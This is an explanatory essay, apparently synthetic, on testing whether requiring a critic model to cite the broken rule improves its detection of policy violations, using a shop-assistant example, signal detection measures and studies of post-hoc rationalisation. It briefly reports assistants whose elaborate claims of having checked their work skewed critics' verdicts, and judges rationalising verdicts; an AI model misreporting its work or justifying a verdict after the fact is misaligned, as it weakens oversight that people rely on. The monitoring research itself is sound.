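# How to test whether citing a rule helps a critic model find violations

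## What a rule-citing critic does, and how detection differs from justification

A critic model is a language model that reads another model's output together with a list of rules and judges whether the output breaks any of them. Researchers also call critics judges, guardrails or overseers. Companies use them to check customer-service transcripts, chatbot conversations and other machine-written text that arrives faster than people can read it. Some critics return only a decision, called a verdict. Others must also name the broken rule, which designers like because an auditor can look it up.

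*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026), a paper on a guardrail of that kind, claims more for the requirement to cite a rule. It argues that the requirement prevents vague judgements tied to no rule and encourages real comprehension of the policy. That is a claim about how well the critic judges, and it is easy to test badly because a verdict that cites a rule looks better founded even when it is no more likely to be right.

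### One reply and six rules

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service assistant under these rules:

1. Confirm the order number before discussing an order.
2. Apologise when goods arrive damaged.
3. State the 30-day return deadline whenever a return comes up.
4. Do not promise a refund until the warehouse has inspected the returned item.
5. Never quote a refund larger than the price paid.
6. Never ask for a full card number.

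A customer complains that a £35 kettle arrived cracked. The assistant replies: "Thank you for confirming order 4471. I'm sorry about the kettle. Please send it back within 30 days. Your £35 refund will be on your card by Friday." The reply's last sentence breaks rule 4. The reply follows the other five rules, including rule 5, since £35 is what the customer paid.

A verdict-only critic reads the reply and all six rules and outputs "violation". A citation-required critic is the same model given the same input, but it must output "violation, rule 4". Li and colleagues use nearly this format. Their critic receives a numbered policy list and returns "safe" or "unsafe, policy n", with more numbers if the text breaks more policies. If the assistant had promised the £35 only after an inspection, both critics should have output "no violation".

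Both critics are given the list of rules. If the verdict-only critic didn't have it, the experiment would compare a critic that has the rules with one that doesn't, which is a different and much less interesting test.

### Detection: hits, false alarms and the threshold

Detection is how well the critic's verdicts separate violating outputs from clean ones, and measuring it takes two numbers. The hit rate, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of real violations that the critic flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean outputs that it flags. Both are needed because a critic that flags every output has a perfect hit rate but is useless, since it also flags every clean output.

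The threshold is how strong the signs of a violation must be before the critic flags a reply. Lowering it raises both rates, because the critic flags more broken replies and more clean ones. So if the hit rate rises, the critic may have become better at telling broken replies from clean ones, or it may just be flagging more replies of both kinds.

Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of human perception, separates these. It treats each reply as giving the critic some amount of evidence of a violation. Broken replies give more on average, but the two groups overlap, so no threshold sorts them perfectly. The measure d' ("d-prime") is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply the theory to models that must decide whether to act, and state the standard estimate:

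d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z takes a percentage and gives the point that has that percentage of the area under the bell curve to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1, and by symmetry z(16%) is about −1.

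Now let a critic read 100 broken replies and 100 clean ones. It flags 84 of the broken and 16 of the clean, so d' is 1 − (−1), or 2. Here is what two different changes to that critic would do, with rounded values:

| Critic | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(hits) | z(false alarms) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 16% | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Lower threshold, same ability | 93% | 31% | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
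| Same false alarms, better ability | 93% | 16% | 1.5 | −1.0 | 2.5 |

Judged by hits alone, both changed critics would look equally improved. Accuracy is no more reliable. On the tool-use benchmark When2Call, Dong and colleagues compare two models with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. One model rarely calls a tool, even where it should, while the other calls one on most examples, including many where it should not. The models distinguish examples that need a tool call from those that don't about equally well, but they differ in their threshold for making one.

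The same thing happens to critics. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models check restaurant recommendations against a customer's stated criteria. They varied the account that came with each recommendation, in which the recommending assistant claimed to have checked its work. When the accounts grew more elaborate and the reviews carried no label saying which restaurant they described, the critics' pooled accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70. False alarms rose from 39% to 60%. Hits stayed at 99% or above, and d' went from 2.42 to 2.68, with no sign of a loss of ability. The critics had become readier to reject. (The d' values deserve some caution. z has no finite value at 100%, so Chen and colleagues had to apply a correction, and with hits this close to the ceiling the correction carries a good deal of the estimate. The rise in false alarms needs no such help.)

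The formula also assumes that the evidence from broken replies and from clean replies has the same spread. If the spreads differ, d' can change slightly with the threshold even when the critic's ability stays the same.

### Justification, and how it comes apart from detection

Justification is how correct and useful the stated reason is, given the verdict. For a rule citation, the simplest measure is the share of hits in which the critic names the gold rule, which is the rule that independent annotators say the output broke. Chen and colleagues call such a catch a "right-reason hit", and 98.1% of the hits in their study were of this kind.

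That figure depends heavily on the task, in which each flawed recommendation failed exactly one criterion and the review that exposed the failure was always on the page. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test, with about twenty rules per policy and credit only for identifying the complete set of broken rules. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, identified the whole set in 54.0% of cases when the rules stood alone, 35.3% when some rules modified others, and 12.9% when the policy used an invented vocabulary. Under this scoring, a critic that flags the right conversation but misses one broken rule gets no credit, even though it can detect a violation without being able to list every rule that was broken.

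The words "given the verdict" matter in the definition because a fluent reason for a false alarm has little value, and may do harm if it persuades someone. *CRITIC-R1* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains its critic accordingly, rewarding it for locating, explaining and fixing an error only when its verdict on the answer is correct. By contrast, *RealCritic* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark that counted a critique as high quality whenever its verdict was correct, which makes the justification score identical to the detection score.

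The two can go right or wrong separately. To see all the cases, suppose the critic must name the rule it takes to govern the reply even when it finds no violation. On the kettle reply it could then produce any of these:

| | Names rule 4 | Names rule 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict: violation (right)** | A catch with a true reason | A catch with a false reason, since the refund equals the price paid |
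| **Verdict: no violation (wrong)** | A miss, though the critic found the right rule and misapplied it | A miss, after the critic checked the wrong rule |

Critics that cite a rule only when they flag a violation never show the bottom row, because their misses come with no rule. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated contact-centre calls, requires a governing guideline at every turn and prints examples of the mixed kinds. In an insurance call, the assistant said a polite goodbye after transferring the caller to a human. The critic correctly found no violation but cited the guideline on transfers instead of the one on ending calls. In a health-care call, the critic raised a false alarm while reasoning about the right guideline. It objected that the assistant had promised an upload link through "this call channel" instead of the patient's selected channel,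 overlooking an earlier step that had made these the same.

A critic can improve at detection or justification without improving at the other. For example, the earlier critic with 84 hits and 16 false alarms might name the gold rule in 60 of its hits, which puts justification at 71%. If a new prompt raises the 60 to 80 without changing any verdicts, justification rises to 95% while d' stays at 2.0. If a different change instead raises the hits to 93, with false alarms still at 16 and the gold rule named in 66 of the hits, detection improves while justification stays at 71%.

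Justification is also subject to a selection effect, because it is measured only on the violations the critic catches. A critic that flags only blatant violations may therefore get a high citation score. If its threshold is lowered, it also catches subtle violations, whose rules are probably harder to identify, so its citation score drops even though it has lost no skill.

Published scores do not always separate detection from justification. On the health-care calls in CompliBench, Kimi-K2.5 caught 89% of the violating turns and GPT-5 caught 78%. On the compliant turns, GPT-5 gave both the right guideline and the right verdict 93% of the time, against 79% for Kimi-K2.5. This second gap does not necessarily show that GPT-5 is better at justification, because every false alarm also lowers the score on compliant turns. If Kimi-K2.5 has a lower threshold for flagging violations, that could produce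 at least part of the gap.

Yang and colleagues' review of GPT-5's errors is more informative. They attributed 180 of 256 missed violations to the critic matching the turn to the wrong guideline. This suggests that finding the right rule and catching the violation are related. It doesn't show that requiring the critic to cite a rule would help, because GPT-5 was already required to do so when it made these errors.

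### An early comparison of judging with explaining

The distinction between detection and justification predates rule-citing critics. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to detect whether an answer contained a flaw and to describe the flaw in writing. They wanted to know whether models could describe all the flaws they could detect. A model that detects that an answer is bad but cannot explain why gives a human supervisor less help than it could in principle.

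One experiment compared a model's ability to detect flaws with its ability to justify them by choosing between two of the model's answers to a question in two ways. The first used the model's own estimate that an answer was flawed. The second used its written critiques, with a human judging whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. The method that picked better answers showed the stronger ability.

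The result depended on the task. The flaw estimate did better than the written critiques on summarisation, by a roughly constant margin from smaller models to larger ones. It also did better on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver must satisfy every clause of a formula. A 3-SAT critique points to one unsatisfied clause, which is about as close as the study comes to a rule citation. The written critiques did better on adding six-digit numbers and on RACE, a reading-comprehension task, so OpenAI's summary that models discriminate better than they critique doesn't fit every task.

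Saunders and colleagues also acknowledged that the comparison was uneven. A human checked the critiques, so the model could raise a doubtful objection and have it rejected without penalty, a kind of search that the bare estimate lacked. However, the model might base its estimate on cues that no critique would mention, such as a writing style typical of careless authors.

These are 2022 models, trained only to imitate human demonstrations. Later work still treats the abilities as distinct but related. *Critique-RL* (2025), which trains critics by reinforcement learning, reports that the critic's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones dropped significantly when it was trained to write helpful critiques without a reward for correct judgement or a penalty for drifting from the earlier model. The experiment removed both at once, so it doesn't show which one mattered. Training the critic's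 judgement also seemed to make its critiques more helpful. Chen and colleagues (2026) found near-perfect citations, which shows that on an easy enough task current models have almost no gap between catching an error and naming it.

### The causal question

Saunders and colleagues compared two things a model can do, but the claim Li and colleagues make for rule citation is about an intervention. The question is whether a critic's verdicts improve when it must name the rule behind each violation it reports. To test this, the same model can judge every output in the same set against the same list of rules twice, first without the citation requirement and then with it, changing nothing else.

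Citing a rule improves detection if the critic gets more hits at the same false-alarm rate, or fewer false alarms at the same hit rate. Scoring justifications can't show whether this happens, if only because the verdict-only critic gives no reasons to score.

It is fairly clear that an output requirement can change a critic's verdicts. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 scenarios and 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published specification of model behaviour. One prompt asked only whether the scenario broke any rule. Another required the critic to write a judgement on each of the 57 rules before its overall verdict. The researchers measured how often the overall verdict disagreed with what the same critic concluded when it saw the rules one at a time. The rule-by-rule requirement made three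 of the models more consistent and two less consistent.

A critic can be consistent without being correct, since one that flags everything, rule by rule and overall, is perfectly consistent. Liao and colleagues had no agreed right answers to score against, and writing 57 judgements is much more demanding than citing one rule number. Their result does make it unsafe to assume that changing the required output leaves the verdicts unchanged, or that it affects every model the same way. Even a clear rise in d' would need an explanation, because a critic that has to cite a rule may also do more computation before it answers, and that computation might help regardless of what it writes.

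## Three explanations of why a citing critic may look better

A critic that must cite a rule may look better than the same critic without that requirement for three reasons. Having to name the rule may improve its judgment. It may judge exactly as before and then attach a suitable rule to its verdict. Or the requirement may change something else, such as making the critic write more before its verdict, and that change may cause the improvement.

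Which explanation is correct matters to anyone designing a critic. If naming the rule improves the verdicts, citations are worth requiring even if nobody reads them. If the critic picks a rule to suit a verdict it has already reached, the citations may save an auditor some time, but they don't help catch more violations and may make the auditor trust the critic too much. If the improvement comes from another change, the designer can probably make that change without requiring citations.

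### Naming the rule improves detection

The refund promise in the kettle reply violates rule 4, which forbids promising a refund before the warehouse has inspected the item. The promise sounds like good service, so a verdict-only critic, which can answer from a general impression of the reply, may miss the violation. A citation-required critic has to give a rule number with every violation it reports, which should push it to search the list and compare the reply with each rule that might apply. This search can also remove false alarms. If the assistant had been curt, a verdict-only critic might have flagged its tone, but a critic that looked for a rule about tone would have found none among the six.

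Li and colleagues call their version of this idea policy anchoring. They came to it after testing existing guardrails, whose verdicts often depended on something other than the rules. DynaGuard-8B, a guardrail built to apply user-written rules, fell from 81.7% to 74.2% accuracy when they reordered the rules, and it often kept its verdict when they deleted the rule that had been violated. They therefore required the guardrail to cite the rules behind every "unsafe" verdict. They describe this requirement as both an inductive bias and a training signal.

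An inductive bias is a tendency, built into a model or its training, to favor some solutions over others. A critic trained only on the labels "safe" and "unsafe" can do well by learning which words usually appear in unsafe examples. That shortcut stops working if the critic must also give the right rule number, especially with the training data that Li and colleagues built. They paired each example with a newly drawn and shuffled list, usually of four to ten rules, so "policy 4" meant something different almost every time and the critic could find the right number only by reading the rules.

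The training signal is the extra information that the rule number adds to the correct answer. A safe-or-unsafe label carries at most one bit. If exactly one of eight rules is broken, its number carries three more, which identify the part of the list that mattered. A critic that correctly guesses "unsafe" but names the wrong rule is still corrected.

This is a good argument, but the paper's experiments don't test it. Li and colleagues removed parts of their training objective one at a time and varied the amount of hidden reasoning, but they never compared their critic with a version that gave no rule number. Their critic beat DynaGuard-8B on the GuardSet-X benchmark, by 96.9% to 81.7%, but it had also trained on other examples from GuardSet-X and reasoned before its verdict, so the rule number is only one of several possible causes.

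The output format raises a further difficulty. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can depend only on what precedes it. Li and colleagues' critic writes the verdict before the rule number, as in "unsafe, policy 4". The number can therefore improve the verdict only if the critic works out the rule beforehand, either because it has to give the number next or because training with numbers has taught it to check the rules. Both are possible, because the critic has a stage of hidden reasoning before the verdict, which Li and colleagues train to retain the relevant clauses. But a critic with that training might search the list just as well without being asked for a number.

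A study of people gives more direct evidence that asking for grounds improves judgement. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge how relevant web pages were to a search query. In one version of the task, workers only rated each page on a four-point scale. In another, they also pasted in two or three sentences from the page that supported their rating. The researchers collected five ratings per page for 700 pages in each version. They then compared these ratings, without using the pasted sentences, with reference ratings from TREC, a long-running programme for evaluating search engines.

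With ratings reduced to "relevant" or "not relevant", a single worker was right 65% of the time without the quotation and 80% with it. Combining five workers' ratings narrowed the gap, to 86% without quotations and 92% with them. The workers who supplied quotations also agreed with one another more often. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, by Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, also reports more reliable judgements with rationales, but it has the same task, platform and number of judgements, so it is probably the same evidence and not a replication.

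McDonnell and colleagues offer two mechanisms for the 15-point gain, which occurred even though nobody read the quotations. Having to justify a rating may make people think harder. It may also discourage cheating, because inventing a plausible quotation takes about as much effort as doing the task honestly, and a fake is easy to spot. A critic model can't earn more by answering at random, so only the first mechanism carries over well, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from it. The timings don't settle this either. Workers who completed at least 20 tasks ended up taking 29 seconds per task with the quotation and 27 without, which suggests little extra thought, but they were slower to reach that speed when they had to quote.

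Two other differences matter for critics. The 15-point gain is in accuracy, which can change with the threshold. Also, the workers quoted the page, whereas a rule-citing critic points to the list of rules. The closest equivalent to their task would be asking a critic to quote "Your £35 refund will be on your card by Friday" without saying what was wrong with it.

A citation might also help by drawing out information the critic has already computed but would otherwise leave out of its verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 open models as judges and found information in their activations that their verdicts didn't reflect. On a benchmark built so that the worse of two answers looks better, the judges' verdicts agreed with human labels only 46% of the time. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, recovered the human label 85%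 of the time, or 69% after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features.

The gap disappeared on two tasks where the judge scored a single answer against a rubric, which makes it less promising for rule citation. Checking one reply against a list of rules is much more like rubric scoring than like choosing between two answers, so a citation may have little unused information to draw out. The case for better detection would then depend on the search producing something new.

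### The critic decides first and cites afterwards

Post-hoc rationalisation means giving a reason that fits a decision already made on other grounds, and the reason can be correct. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, illustrate this with systems that answer questions and cite documents. A model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from memory, then find a document that agrees and cite it. Another model may take the answer from the document and produce the same sentence with the same citation.

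Wallat and colleagues therefore call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. A reader can check whether the document supports the statement, but can't tell from the output whether it had any effect. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations were post-rationalised.

A critic could easily do this with the kettle reply. Suppose it has learned in training that shop assistants shouldn't promise money by a particular day. It flags the reply for that reason, then looks for a rule about refunds and cites rule 4. Its output, "violation, rule 4", is the same as a careful critic's. Only rules 4 and 5 mention refunds, so once the critic has decided that the refund is the problem, it could guess between them and be right half the time. We should therefore expect a high rate of correct citations whether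 the critic uses the rule to reach its verdict or picks the rule afterwards.

Whether critics work this way depends on when they reach a verdict. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) had five small open models write out their reasoning before answering yes-or-no questions. The researchers recorded each model's activations just before the first word of reasoning and trained a probe to predict the final answer from them. They scored the probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

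The probe scored above 0.99 for every model on questions about whether some social behaviour is acceptable, but between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction. Written reasoning also mattered much more for deduction. It raised the accuracy of one model, Gemma 2 9B, from 65% to 90% on deduction, but slightly lowered it on the social questions.

Rule-checking resembles both tasks. Recognising that a reply is rude or reckless is like judging social behaviour, and a model's answer may well be fixed before it writes anything. Working out whether a refund promise meets a condition about warehouse inspections is more like deduction. If the pattern carries over, critics will tend to decide before writing when a violation would look bad under almost any policy, and to work out the answer as they write when the rule is specific to this shop.

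Cox and colleagues also changed answers by shifting the model's activations in the direction the probe had found. This flipped answers more often than random shifts of the same size. Some models then invented facts to support the new answer, and one wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. A critic that behaved like this might misstate a rule to justify its verdict. However, the researchers kept applying the shift while the model wrote, so the experiment shows that this direction influences the answer but doesn't show that the answer was fixed before the first word.

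Later text can change a model's early answer. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, no more than 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they substituted faulty reasoning, every model changed more than half of its answers on a task about spotting anachronisms. A critic may therefore lean towards a verdict from the start but change it after writing down a rule that doesn't fit, as long as it writes the rule before the verdict.

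*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) gives an example of text making answers more accurate. Dalton took three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, from successive stages of training, and had each finish addition problems using working that another had written. Answers were more accurate when the working came from the most fully trained version, whichever version finished the problem. The written steps evidently carried information that the models used, though a rule number contains far less information than a worked sum.

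Difficulty matters in larger models too. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two open models trained to reason at length. They compared how early the final answer could be predicted by a probe on the activations and by a separate model given only the reasoning written so far. On general-knowledge questions, the probe could predict the answer much earlier than the separate model could. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer became predictable from its activations and from its text at about the same rate, while GPT-OSS showed a smaller gap than on general knowledge. Stopping the models once the probe's prediction reached high confidence saved up to 80% of the tokens on general knowledge and 30% on science, with similar accuracy.

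Boppana and colleagues also found that the smallest model derived from DeepSeek-R1 reached its answers later than the full model. How hard a violation is to find depends on the critic, so a large model might immediately detect a violation that a small one needs more reasoning to find.

Early commitment sometimes weakens the case for citation less than it seems to. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a 4-billion-parameter model questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and had it give its verdict on the last of five lines. At each token, they calculated the probability the model assigned to each verdict. They counted the model as committed once it assigned at least 88% to its eventual answer and never switched afterwards. On average, the model committed 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, and the commitment matched its own answer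 even when that answer was wrong.

On the even-or-odd questions, however, the model had written more than half of its response before it committed. A critic might likewise find rule 4 at the tenth token, settle on a verdict at the twelfth and write "violation" at the fortieth. It would have committed well before writing the verdict, but after finding the rule. To support the rationalisation explanation, a study has to show that the critic committed before it found the rule.

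Evidence from models acting as judges is more limited. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) altered the labels attached to summaries and examined how model judges explained their evaluations. The judges frequently rationalised. Structured reasoning prompts reduced this considerably, which suggests that rationalisation depends partly on how the judge is prompted. The study covered only summarisation and gave no confidence intervals.

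Legal judgements come closer to rule citation. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, found that models usually named the right legal authority, but their verdicts often stayed the same when the researchers swapped it for another. No model committed to a verdict before naming the authority. This is at most weak evidence against rationalisation, because the models typically restated the authority from the question in their opening sentence, which left almost no time to commit before it.

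None of the timing studies covers the strongest proprietary models that a company might use as critics today, because reading activations or exact probabilities requires an open model.

### Something else that comes with the requirement does the work

Asking for a citation changes several things at once, and any of them could alter the verdicts. One is the amount of computation the critic does before its verdict. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so a critic that writes more first does more. "Rule 4" is only a few tokens, but a critic that has to choose a rule may first write a paragraph about which one applies. That paragraph might help because it discusses the rules, or just because it is long, in which case filler text might also help.

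Li and colleagues' critic scored 68.1% on DynaBench, a benchmark of user-written rules, with no hidden reasoning steps before the verdict. With ten such steps, in which it wrote no words, it scored 72.2%, so it didn't need to write about the rules to gain four points. But the researchers had trained the hidden steps to retain the relevant clauses, so the gain could as easily have come from silently searching the list of rules as from computation alone.

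*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) has a similar ambiguity. Its model judges normally explained themselves before giving a verdict. When they were told to give only the verdict, their judgements became less consistent in most of the conditions tested, though not necessarily less accurate. Removing the explanation removed both its content and the computation used to write it, so either loss could explain the drop in consistency.

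The requirement may also move the threshold. Supporters of citation expect a critic to drop suspicions that it can't tie to a rule, but some of those suspicions are correct. Here are two things that might happen to the critic from the earlier example when it must cite a rule:

| Critic | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of flags that are right | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only | 84% | 16% | 84% | 2.0 |
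| Citation-required, drops right and wrong suspicions | 69% | 7% | 91% | 2.0 |
| Citation-required, drops only wrong suspicions | 84% | 7% | 92% | 2.5 |

The citation-required critic that dropped right and wrong suspicions alike now misses 31 of every 100 violations, up from 16, and is no better at telling replies that violate a rule from clean ones. An auditor who sees only the flagged replies would still find both citation-required critics much improved, with precision of 91% and 92%.

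The threshold could also move the other way. The question "Which rule does this reply break?" suggests that the reply breaks one, and the critic can usually find a rule in a long list that fits loosely. Such a prompt would raise both hits and false alarms.

*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that reasoning improves overall accuracy in detecting safety problems and hallucinations but can lower the hit rate when very few false alarms are acceptable. Companies often run critics under that constraint because each false alarm takes up someone's time. A citation requirement that works by prompting more reasoning could therefore improve a benchmark score while making the deployed critic worse.

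A citing critic may also look better because of its output format. A verdict-only critic returns a word or two, while a citation-required critic fills in a small form. In an experiment with 57 rules, Liao and colleagues found that a more demanding form can make some models more consistent and others less so.

The last possible explanation is that asking the critic to name the broken rule makes it read the rules more closely, because the request implies that the list matters. A verdict-only critic might read just as closely if its prompt said "Compare the reply with every rule before you decide." This is close to the search explanation, since in both cases the critic catches more violations because it checks the rules. They differ on whether the critic has to write the citation to get that benefit. If the instruction to compare produces the whole gain, a designer can get better detection without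 citations.

### Where the explanations part

Five tests can help separate these explanations. The simplest compares the critics' hits at equal false alarms, which removes the effect of a moved threshold. Another varies whether the critic writes the citation before or after the verdict. A matched-compute control gives a second critic as much computation as the one that must cite, but doesn't ask it for a citation. A deletion test removes the broken rule from the critic's input, so a reply that broke only that rule no longer breaks any rule the critic was given. Finally, researchers can train one critic with rule numbers and another without.

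In the table, "no difference" allows for jitter, the rate at which a critic's verdicts change when the identical prompt is run again.

| Test | Naming the rule improves detection | The critic decides first and cites afterwards | Something else does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits at equal false alarms | More hits with the citation | No difference | More hits if computation, format or closer reading helps; no difference if only the threshold moved |
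| Citation before or after the verdict | Larger gain with the citation first, unless the critic works out the rule silently | No difference | Larger gain with the citation first if the extra text helps; similar gain either way if closer reading helps |
| Matched compute | The citation-required critic stays ahead | No difference | The gap closes if computation caused it, but may remain if format or closer reading did |
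| Deletion of the broken rule | The verdict changes to "no violation" more often than a verdict-only critic's does | The verdict often stays, and the critic cites another rule | Both critics change their verdicts about equally often, unless the requirement prompts closer reading |
| Training with citations | Better detection, perhaps even when the critic no longer has to cite | Better citations, same verdicts | Equally long training answers without rule numbers help as much |

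No single row is decisive. Deletion is the easiest to misread. It shows whether the verdict depends on the rule, but it can't show that the critic had to cite the rule. A model takes in the whole prompt before it writes anything, so a critic could read rule 4, decide that the reply breaks it, and only then add the citation. Removing the rule would then change the verdict, even though writing the citation had contributed nothing.

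Each explanation can also be partly true, and their effects can cancel out. A critic might get better at telling broken replies from clean ones but also flag replies less readily, so its hit rate doesn't change. Different explanations may apply to different violations. Suppose that, at the same false-alarm rate, a verdict-only critic catches 84 of 100 broken replies and a citation-required critic catches those and nine more. The 84 may be blatant cases in which the critic reached its verdict at once and then chose a rule to match. If a verdict-only critic given as much computation as the citation-required critic catches 89, computation accounts for about five of the extra nine, which leaves at most four for the citation itself.

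## Which violations to test on, and how to score a catch

All of these tests need labelled examples of replies that break a rule and replies that don't. A poor choice of replies or labels, or of scoring method, can give one critic an unfair advantage. Some violations are unusually easy to find by going down a list of rules, and some ways of counting catches give a higher score to whichever critic writes more.

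### Planted and real violations

Researchers usually plant the violations they test on, because real ones are scarce. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) examined 587 AI agent runs that a medical benchmark's own grader had passed, and the paper's step-by-step checker flagged nine. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of model errors, says natural errors are unpredictable and expensive to annotate. Researchers who plant an error already know where it is and which rule it breaks.

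Yang and colleagues planted violations in contact-centre calls. They had a language model rewrite some of a company's guidelines so that no reply could satisfy both the original and the rewritten version, then had a simulated agent follow the rewritten guidelines. In the online shop, the same method might change rule 4 to "Tell the customer which day the refund will arrive", and an assistant that obeyed it would write the kettle reply.

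Violations planted this way contradict a single rule almost point for point. A real assistant might break rule 4 because it lost track of an earlier message or was trying to calm an angry customer, and its reply may look nothing like the rule. Requiring a citation encourages the critic to compare the reply with each rule in turn, so it could help a lot with planted violations and very little with real ones.

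Yang and colleagues also selected for difficulty. They kept a rewritten guideline only if a model acting as judge failed to notice that the resulting reply broke the original. Selecting against a critic that resembles one of those under test can manufacture a difference between them. Suppose the verdict-only critic and the citation-required critic each catch 80 of 100 violations, and 12 violations escape both. If a researcher keeps only the 20 that the verdict-only critic missed, it now scores zero, while the citation-required critic catches eight. (The judge that Yang and colleagues used read one guideline instead of a whole list, so it's hard to say which critic their selection would favour.)

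Planted violations aren't always easier to spot than real ones. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested critic models at OpenAI on two sets of bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted the first set and were supposed to check that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three tries. The second set was bugs that human raters had already noticed in ordinary answers. The inserted bugs were harder for people to spot and more severe on average. But the second set left out every bug the raters had missed, so this result doesn't show that real bugs are easy to spot.

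The choice of set also affected which critic looked better. On the inserted bugs, a critic trained by reinforcement learning missed substantially fewer than ChatGPT did. On the bugs that raters had noticed, the same critic could be less thorough than ChatGPT, partly because training had made it more conservative. ChatGPT also had more training overall, and when the critic was compared with a version that had a similar amount, it did better on these bugs too. Still, a researcher who tested only on inserted bugs wouldn't have known that the critic could be less thorough than ChatGPT.

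*DetailVerifyBench* (2026), a newer comparison, found planted errors much easier to locate than real ones. It asked models to locate errors in long image captions and scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the hit rate with precision. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview scored 0.64 on planted errors and 0.10 on real ones, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 and 0.07. A planted error is a small change to otherwise clean text, whereas a real one is connected to how the model wrote the whole caption. The models ranked in much the same order on both sets, which supports using planted errors to choose between models. It is weaker support for using them here, because the two critics are the same model and the difference between them may be small. That difference may also exist only for the kind of errors that planting produces, which are small and made to fit a rule.

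*HalluPeer* (2026) gives the best evidence that training on planted errors carries over to real ones. It trained detectors on false claims planted in reviews of scientific papers, then ran them on 1,161 real reviews, in which people had found 20 genuine errors. The best detector flagged all 20, along with 22.1% of the clean reviews. That is about 250 false alarms, so only about 7% of its flags were right. The result is encouraging, but with only 20 errors the true hit rate could be as low as 83%, so the test can't distinguish between two critics that both do well.

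A critic can also learn the habits of whatever produced its training examples. *HalluPeer* checked for this by training detectors on errors written by one model and testing them on errors written by two others. On the basic detection task, F1 changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. The detectors therefore probably hadn't learned one model's style, but they may still have learned patterns created by the error categories and the instructions for planting errors, which stayed the same.

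Planting doesn't guarantee correct labels either. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out that a model told to make an error may fail to make one, and that the untouched texts may already contain errors. Contracts probably have the second problem. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) planted flaws in real contracts and asked models whether each document contained any. On one kind of flaw, wording made ambiguous enough to conflict with the law, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a hit rate of 92%, but its precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 95% of the unaltered contracts. It may have been flagging almost everything, but real contracts do contain ambiguous wording, so some of those false alarms may have been correct.

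The safest main test is therefore a set of real violations that nobody used to train or tune either critic. *OptArgus* (2026), a study of errors in mathematical models written by AI, collected real errors, for example, by giving the same 484 problems to 13 AI models and having experts review all 6,292 results. It kept these results separate from a clean set and a set with planted errors. A shop could do the same with several assistants and a few hundred customer messages. Planted violations would still be useful for developing the prompts and for covering rules that real assistants rarely break.

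### Held-out replies, rules and domains

"Held out" can mean that the critic has never met these replies, these rules, or this kind of business. Each supports a different conclusion:

| New to the critic | Example for the online shop | What a gain would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | New conversations under the same six rules | Citing helps on these rules, and not because the critic remembers the replies | The critic may have learned what breaking these six rules usually looks like |
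| Rules | "Do not offer store credit in place of a refund" | Citing helps the critic apply a rule from its text | The gain may depend on familiarity with shops |
| Domain | An insurer's calls and guidelines | Citing helps in another line of business | The violations may come from the same planting process |

A team deciding whether to require citations from its own critic needs only new replies to test it on. Testing Li and colleagues' claim that citation encourages comprehension of the policy requires new rules, because a critic can do well on familiar rules without reading them. Even if nobody has trained the critic for the task, the test replies must not be ones used to write its prompt or set its threshold.

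Test cases from a new domain often differ less from the training data than the domain's name suggests. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on 1,400 examples from airline calls, and it outperformed leading general models, including on health-care and insurance calls it had never seen. However, the same process planted the violations in all three domains, and some guidelines, such as the duty to show empathy, apply in much the same form in every contact centre. The result shows that the judge can handle a new subject, but it is weaker evidence that the judge can handle new rules and almost no evidence that it can catch real violations.

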